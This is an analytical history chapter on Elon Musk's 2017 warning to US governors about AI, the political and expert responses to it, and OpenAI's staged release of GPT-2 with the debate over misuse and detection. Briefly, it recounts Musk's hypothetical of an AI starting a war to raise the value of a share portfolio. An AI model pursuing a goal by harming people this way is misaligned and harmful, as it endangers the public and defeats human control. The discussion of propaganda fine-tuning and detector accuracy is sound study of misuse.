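Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office removing regulations. He told Musk he was surprised to hear him propose new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said people who heard about a colourless, odourless, explosive gas would want to ban it, and then nobody would have natural gas. He also asked what Musk wanted policymakers to do "beyond slow down".

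"Right now the government does not even have insight," Musk replied. He proposed an ordinary regulatory agency that would first find out what AI developers were doing and then make rules to protect the public. He expected AI companies ("most of them, not mine") to complain that rules would stifle innovation and drive the industry to China. He rejected this argument because regulation had not driven Boeing to China.

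Both men wanted the government to understand AI before regulating it. But Musk, unlike Ducey, was already sure that the agency would find a reason for rules, and that people who understood AI would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". Ducey's example of natural gas works if people can learn from early accidents, as they could with gas because each explosion did limited damage. Musk's argument was that the damage from an AI accident might not be limited. He gave the governors one scenario to support this but did not estimate how likely it was.

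His request was more definite than the one he had made in 2014, because he now wanted an agency and had a first task for it. He still did not say which companies would have to report to it, what they would have to disclose, or what discovery would justify a pause. He was also addressing the wrong audience, since the governors could have lobbied for a federal agency but had no power to create one. The regulators he gave as models, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, were federal, and GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting* took him to be proposing a federal agency.

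Musk had also asked, within the hour, both for regulators to gather information, which would require a legal right to question companies, and for them to make every company pause, which would require the power to stop their work. In August, on a Tesla earnings call, he retreated to the milder request. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, quoted him as saying that "insight is different from oversight" and that the government should have at least insight. He complained that people had attacked a "straw man" by writing that he wanted to stop AI development. This was only partly fair, because he had told the governors that regulators should make companies pause and "slow down".

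### How the governors and the press responded

Three days after the speech, Hickenlooper told National Public Radio (NPR) that "you could have heard a pin drop." He compared the experience to being in the presence of Thomas Edison and said he had spent more time thinking about the warning than anything else he heard that weekend. KPBS carried the interview in *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

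Hickenlooper understood the case for early regulation and added another reason for it. Once an industry is established, he said, regulating it means taking something away from people who already have it. But when he described the danger, he talked about weapons and about attacks that cut off a city's electricity or water. These are things people might do with AI, whereas Musk's example was about an AI that nobody had told to attack anyone.

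When NPR asked what states could do, Hickenlooper suggested that a group of Republican and Democratic governors work through possible solutions together, as some were trying to do with health care. He did not propose a law or a state agency.

Hickenlooper was describing the mood of the room, where, according to KQED, some politicians doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Although Musk had surprised his hosts by talking about AI, the National Governors Association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* still listed his session under new technologies, "specially in the issues of energy and transportation".

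Several reporters gave the warning more prominence than it had at the meeting. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, wrote that Musk had called for "swift and decisive government intervention", but also noted that AI had taken up only a small part of the hour. Higgins's Wall Street Journal report, *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, accurately described Musk's request as insight first and rules second, and included Ducey's objection. Axios led with Musk's prediction that cars would have no steering wheels in 20 years. The Register ran a joking headline like those of 2014, *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017), which continued, "Or at least may seriously inconvenience humans".

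### What Musk wanted from governors in private

Before his public appearance in Providence, Musk also asked some of the governors to lift laws requiring manufacturers to sell cars through independent dealers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017). Many US states have such laws, and Tesla wanted to sell directly to customers.

CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* described three of Musk's private meetings with governors. Tesla had requested the one with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that the company said blocked it from selling cars there. Edwards told Musk to come to Louisiana and work out a compromise with the state's car dealers. Musk also discussed direct sales with Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut, their representatives confirmed. Musk did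 not mention the dealership laws in his public remarks.

Musk wanted a specific change to a car dealership law and spoke to officials who could help make it, but he addressed more than 30 governors at once about AI and left them to work out what to do. This does not show that he cared more about cars, because Tesla had been fighting the dealership laws for years and other states had already found compromises, while nobody had drafted a law on advanced AI that a governor could copy. Still, a governor who wanted to help Musk after the Providence meeting would have known how to do so on car sales but not on AI.

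### Replies from AI researchers and Zuckerberg

Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, collected replies for the science magazine Discover. Oren Etzioni, who had disputed the fears about superintelligence in 2016, called Musk's concern an "obsession" that distracted from jobs and weapons. He wanted people to distinguish "between science and science fiction", and wrote that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He proposed better public education and "AI guardians", AI systems that check whether other AI systems obey the law, instead of a new agency. He therefore accepted that AI needed supervision, but he did not say who would make companies use the guardians.

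Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called the remarks alarmist. He had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away, and he expected safety researchers to have the necessary safeguards ready by then. Yet he agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating immediately. He wanted them to regulate the "stupid AI" already in use, which could make biased decisions, invade privacy, distort political debate and control weapons.

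Walsh's confidence depended on safety research succeeding within those 50 years. Musk had funded some of that research with a 2015 donation, so on this point they disagreed mainly about whether research would be enough.

Martin Ford, a writer on automation, took the warning more seriously than Etzioni did. He called Musk's concerns legitimate but thought they would not apply for at least 30 to 50 years, and he feared that restrictions would let China win a "critical race". Musk's remark about Boeing did not address this fear, because he had argued only that American companies would not move to China, while Ford worried that Chinese companies would overtake American ones.

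Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had signed the 2015 open letter, told NPR that people were projecting human traits onto machines. He said the desire to dominate was linked to testosterone, "which AI systems won't have". But the AI in Musk's hypothetical starts a war to increase the value of a share portfolio, not because it wants to dominate anyone.

The best-known reply came from Zuckerberg, LeCun's employer, who was answering questions on a live Facebook broadcast from his garden on 23 July. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), a viewer said they had recently watched an interview in which Musk called AI his largest fear for the future. Zuckerberg answered that he was optimistic and did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". Fortune (2017) quoted him as adding, "in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible."

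Two days later Musk wrote on Twitter, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." The same day Zuckerberg published further comments, mentioning that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Fortune read this as a hint that he understood AI well enough. But an award for work on a narrow task is weak evidence about whether people could control general AI. Neither man discussed the agency that Musk had proposed.

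### The charge of self-interest

By 2017 some people thought Musk was warning about AI for his own benefit. KQED quoted a Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd, who reported that critics thought him "interested less in saving the world than in buffing his brand" and saw his speeches as part of a sales strategy.

Musk did gain publicity in Providence, but it was odd for the head of Tesla to want an AI regulator. He had just told the governors that almost all new cars would drive themselves within ten years, and any agency that investigated the most advanced AI might well have investigated Tesla's. His promise that his own companies would not complain was easy to make.

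A compulsory pause would have suited Musk better, because a pause helps whoever is behind. He was co-chairman of OpenAI, which he had helped to found in 2015. He later sued OpenAI and its leaders for abandoning its non-profit mission. At the trial, he testified that he had meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, which in his view then had all the money, computing power and talent in AI (AP, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

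OpenAI was then a non-profit, so Musk could not have expected to earn money from it directly. However, The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reports that OpenAI's lawyer confronted him in court with emails showing that he had supported turning it into a for-profit company and a takeover by Tesla. He left OpenAI in February 2018, seven months after the Providence meeting, and his stated reason was a conflict with Tesla's own work on AI (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). If he already planned for OpenAI to become a for-profit company or part of Tesla in July 2017, he had more to gain from slowing Google down than the governors could have known.

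The charge is much stronger for 2023. That year Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause in developing AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and launched xAI, a for-profit competitor. OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether he had disclosed the new company when he signed the letter (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). The judge also remarked that despite the risks he described, Musk was building a company "in the exact same space". The jury rejected his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's promises as a charity, so the verdict is not evidence of why he had warned the governors.

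Musk had been giving the same warning since 2014, and he gave $10 million to safety research in 2015, eight years before he had an AI company to protect. His worry is therefore unlikely to have been only a sales pitch, though he could have been sincere and also seen an advantage in slowing Google. A selfish motive would not have made the warning false. Zuckerberg also had a large business interest in AI, so his optimism deserves the same scrutiny.

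### The FUTURE of AI Act

On 12 December 2017, five months after the speech, senators and representatives from both parties introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. It would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee with 19 voting members, six of them from private industry. The committee would have had 540 days to report.

The bill only partly matched Musk's request for insight. Its sponsors defined general AI as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person, and put it within the committee's remit. They also wanted the committee to study whether AI would outpace the rules that protect consumers. The many other subjects listed included investment, retraining, bias, privacy and opportunities in rural areas, but not extinction or loss of human control. The committee could have held hearings and taken testimony, but the bill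 gave it no power to make companies answer questions. Musk's agency would have needed that power, since the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer information.

The bill's sponsors gave mainly economic reasons for it. Senator Todd Young said in his office's statement, *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that AI could "drastically boost our economy" and that the country should study and prepare for it. The statement mentions neither Musk nor the governors. The bill's timing alone is poor evidence that Musk influenced it, since the White House had been holding workshops on the same economic questions a year before he spoke.

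Neither version of the bill became law. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead after referral to committee. The House version attracted eight cosponsors, and ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) dates the last major action on it to May 2018.

### California and the Asilomar principles

California's legislators went further, in words, by endorsing 23 principles for the development of AI. AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers had agreed on the principles in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009, in work led by the Future of Life Institute. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California Assembly, introduced the resolution endorsing them in April 2018, and the state Senate gave it final approval unanimously on 30 August.

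The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces the whole list. Most of the principles concern matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and human control, but the last five are about the long term. One calls for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Another requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves or copies itself in a way that could lead to rapid gains, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. A state legislature had formally endorsed preparing for the danger Hawking and Musk had described.

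The endorsement committed California to very little. The resolution expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" and instructed a clerk to send out copies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". CalMatters' *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists four hearings between June and August, the longest lasting 31 minutes. More than 60 Assembly members co-authored the resolution, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but such broad support is easier to get for a measure that costs nothing and isn't binding.

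Musk's name did play a part in California's resolution. Nick-Kearney, in *Kiley*, quotes the assemblyman as saying that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that "Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking have endorsed it". Kiley wanted to start a conversation between legislators and researchers because he expected AI to shake "just about every policy area". He cited Musk as one of several famous supporters and did not mention the Providence speech, which came six months after the principles. The evidence therefore connects the resolution to Musk's signature and to the institute he had funded, but gives no reason to think that California would have acted differently without the speech.

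### "Nobody listened"

The resolution was filed on 7 September 2018. According to The Singju Post, Musk gave a long interview on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. He told Rogan that he had tried to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) quoted him as saying, "This was futile. I tried for years. Nobody listened."

In the same interview, Musk said he had spoken to Congress, "all 50 governors" and President Obama, who "certainly listened", according to Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors*. The National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting* puts attendance at more than 30 governors. At least one of them, Hickenlooper, repeated Musk's argument for early regulation on national radio.

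The complaint makes more sense if Musk meant that nobody had done what he asked. In 2018 no federal agency was inspecting AI laboratories or had the power to make them pause. But according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI*, he also told Rogan that this was normal, because a new technology first has to cause damage or death, and then an outcry, an investigation and years of rule-making follow. If so, governments would have been slow to act even if they had listened carefully.

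His private lobbying of Obama is harder to check. In a 2023 tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk wrote that he had used his only one-to-one meeting with Obama as president "to encourage AI regulation" instead of promoting Tesla or SpaceX. Fortune noted that the two had dined in San Francisco in February 2015. Musk repeated this account under oath in April 2026, according to Tech Times' *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026). The article reproduces a social media post that summarised his testimony as saying he "was not taken seriously" because AI was not yet smart enough.

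Musk is the only source for what he asked Obama to do, and in 2026 he was suing OpenAI and had an interest in showing that he had long worried about safety. Obama confirmed in 2016 that he had discussed the danger with Musk, though Obama thought general AI was distant. Musk's two versions are therefore compatible, since Obama could have listened politely and still decided that other threats came first.

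## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the mockery it met

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, the research organisation that Musk had helped to found and had left in 2018, announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent English. At first it published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Journalists reported this as a story about an AI "too dangerous to release". Many researchers working on language software thought the decision was pointless or a publicity stunt. OpenAI published the full program nine months later and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

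### How GPT-2 worked

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk*, explained the training with an unfinished sentence, "When it's cold outside, my car has trouble". The program assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "starting", and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make that word more likely. It repeats this with millions of examples. To generate text, the program selects a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

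The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages. As a rough test of quality, OpenAI's researchers used only pages from Reddit links that had earned at least three points from other users.

GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate a little without being trained for those tasks, though much less well than specialised systems. In 2016 some researchers had told the White House that general AI might be approaching if one method began to replace several separate ones, and GPT-2 was a faint early example of this. But it repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI found about half of its attempts reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit.

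### What OpenAI withheld and what it feared

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it was concerned about large language models "being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The possible misuses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing.

All of these are things that people would do with the program. The announcement contains nothing about a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal or resists correction, so this was a different kind of warning from Hawking's and Musk's. The warning was only indirectly connected with general AI. OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would one day lead it to publish less, and it wanted researchers to start working out how to make such decisions. Jack Clark, its policy director, explained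 in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that if researchers succeeded in building general AI, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them where none existed.

OpenAI called its staged release an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It also wanted governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society more systematically. This resembled the "insight" that Musk had requested in 2017, but OpenAI did not propose a regulator.

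In February OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but did not commit to publishing the larger models. It announced a staged release only in May, when it said it would publish models of increasing size and assess the effects after each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the four steps.

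| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four models |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and an updated report |

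OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some older articles use those figures.

### From a doubt to a headline

Many headlines about GPT-2 used the word "dangerous", which does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. One was *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (Robitzski, 2019), which the World Economic Forum illustrated with a photograph of a humanoid robot. Zachary Lipton collected other headlines in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). Wired called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public", and a Guardian headline included the phrase "brace for the robot apocalypse".

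According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI said it had withheld GPT-2 because it was not completely sure the model was safe, and that it was more worried about text generators in general than about this one. The phrase "too dangerous to release" sounds like a test result, but OpenAI had not established that GPT-2 was dangerous and had not claimed to.

The Next Web held OpenAI partly responsible for the confusion. OpenAI had sent selected journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing such models, and reporters combined the two into one story. As in the coverage of Musk's remarks at MIT in 2014, the articles were often better than their headlines. The Next Web thought most of the reporting was quite deep but doubted that the public had read past the headlines.

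### "Nothing special"

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the general response was amazement and concern. He said most academic researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, responded negatively. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention.

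Lipton made the first complaint in detail. GPT-2 used standard methods on a larger scale, and he thought any of dozens of laboratories might have produced something similar within a month or two. In 2015 he had trained a program that wrote fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He agreed that such technology posed some risk to society, but could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding one model when everyone in the field was working on the same thing.

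Howard accepted that there was no real advance in the algorithm, but he thought the hardest part of developing a technology is usually showing that something is possible, and OpenAI had done that. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, but only GPT-2 had made people pay attention. Under Lipton's own article, a Northwestern University professor who had published on machine learning in the 1980s commented that he had no idea programs could now write such long, coherent passages.

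In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, used test results to answer the charge. One test, LAMBADA, has a program predict a word that depends on a long stretch of earlier text. Researchers measure the result as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the program is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. The best previous result OpenAI cited was 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2.

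The critics were right that the algorithm was not new, but what people can do with a program depends on how well it works. Zelikman also noticed that performance was still improving as the models grew and concluded that further gains were likely, as OpenAI had predicted in its announcement. Researchers who thought a larger version of a known program was hardly news were therefore dismissing the trend that would produce much more capable systems.

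### Jokes and the charge of publicity-seeking

Several well-known researchers made fun of the decision. Yann LeCun, who had told NPR in 2017 that AI would not want to dominate people, joked on Twitter that every new human might also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" He labelled the post as trolling. Lipton mentioned "comedic jabs" by Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht as well. Another Twitter user suggested that OpenAI rename itself "AIGatekeeper".

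OpenAI was worried about how cheaply and widely language models could spread lies, though LeCun's joke contains a reasonable point, since people had long spread lies without them. Zelikman described how companies and governments already fake popular support online, a practice known as astroturfing. It is slow and expensive if people write every message, and easy to spot if they copy one message many times, as happened with fake comments in the American debate over rules for internet providers. A program like GPT-2 could write thousands of different messages at almost no cost.

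According to Lipton, Anima Anandkumar, another AI researcher, accused OpenAI of using the claim of danger as clickbait. Matt Gardner, a language researcher whose tweet The Next Web reproduced, complained that journalists had seen the large model before publication while no researcher he knew of had. Lipton thought that OpenAI had a history of promoting immature work through its blog and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion of misuse.

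There were grounds for suspicion. A company that says its product is too powerful to publish is also advertising it, whereas Hawking had no product to promote when he gave his warnings. And if OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-2 was dangerous, independent specialists could have told it more than reporters could.

But there is also evidence that the concern was sincere. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was a detailed study of the subject, and Howard pointed out that its lead author now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision. OpenAI also thanked several outsiders for commenting on drafts of its announcement, among them Allan Dafoe, who had disputed Etzioni's survey in 2016, and the law professor Ryan Calo. Lipton himself thought that the fake articles could plausibly have worried OpenAI's staff, and that both sides might be partly right.

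OpenAI also needed some publicity to start the public discussion it said it wanted. Zelikman defended the drama on those grounds, arguing that merely delaying publication until better laws existed would have sounded like a threat, whereas a plain refusal made people talk. But as The Next Web observed, most of them talked about the publicity instead of fake text.

### Whether secrecy harmed research

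Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI should publish the model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that governments have to restrict access to destructive technologies, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. A deception, however, loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be faked. Photoshop later made such changes easy for schoolchildren, and Zhang thought society had survived because everyone knew about it.

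He therefore thought the best protection against fake text was to let as many people as possible see what the program could do. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's programs, and open publication let them check surprising claims. Mitchell similarly objected that OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research in an academic paper, but nobody could verify the results without the weights and the data.

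Zelikman doubted the comparison with Photoshop. He argued that people use pictures mostly to support what they say in words, so they would lose much more if they stopped trusting written text. He also asked what the public would do once it knew about fake text, since knowing would be of limited help if people could not tell which messages were fake. Websites could check every user's identity, but that would end anonymity, and listening only to people one already trusted would be useless on a public forum.

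In practice, the two men wanted fairly similar things. Zhang accepted a short delay in releasing some deceptive technologies and wanted OpenAI to commit to a publication date. Zelikman wanted non-profit institutions to have access to the model for well-defined research. From May onwards, OpenAI came close to doing both. It adopted a loose schedule and shared the larger models with selected partners, though it never committed to a date.

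### The students who copied it

The remaining objection was that OpenAI could not keep the model to itself for long. The day after the announcement, Howard estimated that training a copy would cost around $50,000, though trial and error might double that. OpenAI had trained the previous model in a month on eight graphics processors, and the new one was ten times as large, so he calculated that training it in a month would require renting about 80.

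Howard therefore thought that secrecy would give people at least a couple of months to prepare. He compared this to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others get ready before revealing the details. But he also saw that secrecy would hurt small organisations that wanted to study the program or build defences, because they could not easily spend $100,000, while a foreign government that wanted to influence an election could. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should publish the model.

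In August, after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University released a replica of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language modelling. The students rebuilt the collection of web pages from OpenAI's description and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. On most tests, their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's. They valued the computing time, which Google provided, at about $50,000, in line with Howard's estimate before he allowed for mistakes.

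The students published their copy because they thought models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text generated by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that secrecy slowed this defensive research more than it prevented copying. Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, had reached a similar view because their largest model recognised text by Grover models with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that publication had benefits, but replied that it also makes misuse possible and that such defences can fail.

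Withholding GPT-2 may still have had an effect, even though the copy showed that the model could be reproduced cheaply. According to OpenAI, more than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 by August, yet none had published a full-size model before then. Some had deliberately held back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, he reported that his model matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse, so copying GPT-2 was harder than it looked.

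OpenAI thus gained about six months, longer than Howard had counted on. Whether this was useful depends on what people did with the time.

### What the nine months revealed

OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to its unpublished models for research. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the program the opening of a New York Times article, let it write the rest, and chose the most readable results. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

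Choosing the best results made GPT-2 look better than it was. It showed fairly what a propagandist could do by editing the output, but not what a program could do by posting large amounts of text online unsupervised. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study, in which software screened out common faults and nobody chose the best stories. Readers rated each story for clarity, accuracy and believability, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

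OpenAI said that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to publish the full model. This argument was sound for the final release, which scored only 0.19 points higher than the model already public, but it is less reassuring about the earlier ones. The increase from the medium model to the next was more than three times as large, and OpenAI had released that next model in August, when it said Cornell's earlier results had made it generally more cautious.

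Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. The resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. The misuse OpenAI had imagined in February was therefore technically possible, at least for people with some skill.

GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably where most messages were genuine. OpenAI built a program that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, in tests where half of the samples were genuine. Suppose a website ran such a program on a million messages, 10,000 of them machine-written, and it misjudged 5% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written messages but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of the flagged messages would be genuine. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

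Text from larger models was also harder to detect. A simpler OpenAI detector identified the smallest model's text with 88% accuracy but the largest model's with only 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI therefore recommended that websites also look at other signs, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an IP address.

OpenAI watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The people who discussed it seemed to know little about the technology. The talk had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that news coverage of the February announcement had prompted it. If they were right, OpenAI's warning briefly drew the attention of potential misusers to GPT-2.

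### Why the quiet did not settle the argument

OpenAI's worries were not necessarily unfounded, because it could see only part of what was happening. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers, and well-resourced groups such as those working for governments. They considered the last group the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but also the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

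The timing of OpenAI's finding also limits what can be concluded from it. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model, but until that day most people had access only to smaller versions or, from August, to the students' copy. The lack of visible abuse of those models over nine months doesn't show what people would have done with the full version if OpenAI had released it in February.

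The lack of reported misuse also has several possible explanations. GPT-2's writing may have been too poor to be worth abusing, or human propagandists may already have been cheap enough. The delayed release may also have discouraged misuse or given websites time to prepare. The first two explanations suggest that the caution was unnecessary, and the third suggests that it worked. Any of them would account for the lack of reported cases.

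Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still difficult to get a language model to produce consistently convincing messages without a person checking them. None of the discussions they saw came close to producing a working tool, even though smaller models were freely available. On balance, GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

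A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. Whether OpenAI's was reasonable depends on how likely the harm seemed in February 2019, how bad it might have been and what drawbacks the delay had. Nobody estimated the first two. The delay mainly hurt researchers, who waited nine months for the full model, and open publication, if others followed the example. This does not prove that OpenAI was right, since anyone could defend a needless precaution by saying that it might have worked. OpenAI could have made its experiment more informative by stating in advance what result would show that it had been too cautious.

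Opinions at the time were less divided than the jokes suggest. When MIT Technology Review asked for views in August, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an association that included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little, because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

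Mitchell at first found the "too dangerous" headline overwrought, but her view changed when she tried the 774-million-parameter model. She typed in the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and GPT-2 continued with a fluent, frightening passage that cited two real but irrelevant scientific papers. She had needed several attempts to get the passage, and it contradicted itself, but she wrote that she "began to understand" why OpenAI had hesitated.

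### A precedent for specialists

People who study how to publish AI models continued to take the episode seriously. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large, adaptable models, described the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommended that independent auditors examine a model during such a release. It also proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. Such a board would have addressed Gardner's complaint that OpenAI had chosen its own first audience.

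*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that GPT-2's staged release had caused debate but that some researchers still recommended the method. It also described how the method failed in 2022, when Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days after access began. A staged release gives people time only while the developer keeps the unpublished model secure and nobody else publishes an equivalent. For GPT-2, that time ended in August 2019, when the Brown students released their copy.

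### Crying wolf

Outside this specialist discussion, people were still joking about GPT-2 years later. On 8 April 2026 a user of the technology forum Hacker News reposted an old Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter wanted someone to compile the "classic OpenAI moments", starting with GPT-2 and including later rumours that the company had achieved general AI. The commenter used OpenAI's programming assistant and had nothing against the technology, but found years of exaggerated claims funny and tiresome.

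Critics accused OpenAI of crying wolf. They said it had raised the alarm over a harmless program, which gave people less reason to believe AI companies that later warned about more capable ones. The Next Web raised a similar concern in 2019, writing that such headlines damaged the media's credibility and distorted politicians' views of AI.

The boy who cried wolf knew there was no wolf, whereas OpenAI said it was unsure whether there was a danger and invited people to disagree. The analogy also lumps all warnings about AI together. The fact that GPT-2 did not flood the internet with lies has little bearing on whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves, though it has some bearing on how well OpenAI judged the risks of its own products.

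Warnings about uncertain dangers will also often look false afterwards. Someone who warns of ten separate dangers, each with a one in ten chance of happening, should expect nine of them not to happen, even if every estimate is correct. To avoid false alarms altogether, that person would have to wait until each danger was nearly certain, which for some would be too late. The answer is to say how likely the danger is. OpenAI did say it was uncertain, without giving a number, but the headlines left that out.

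There is little evidence on whether the GPT-2 episode reduced trust in later warnings. One forum commenter still cited it as a reason for disbelief seven years later, but a single comment can't establish how many people felt the same way. Some of the best-known sceptics were already sceptical before the release. LeCun had rejected Musk's warning in 2017, and Etzioni had been arguing since 2016 that experts did not fear superintelligence.

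Etzioni's case suggests that people can reject one warning about AI and act on another. He disliked the fanfare around GPT-2 and considered fears of superintelligence a distraction, but the institute he ran adopted a staged release for Grover. Fake text was a near and familiar problem, and a staged release took little effort and followed an example OpenAI had already set. Hawking and Musk had not offered other laboratories a precaution that was as easy to copy.

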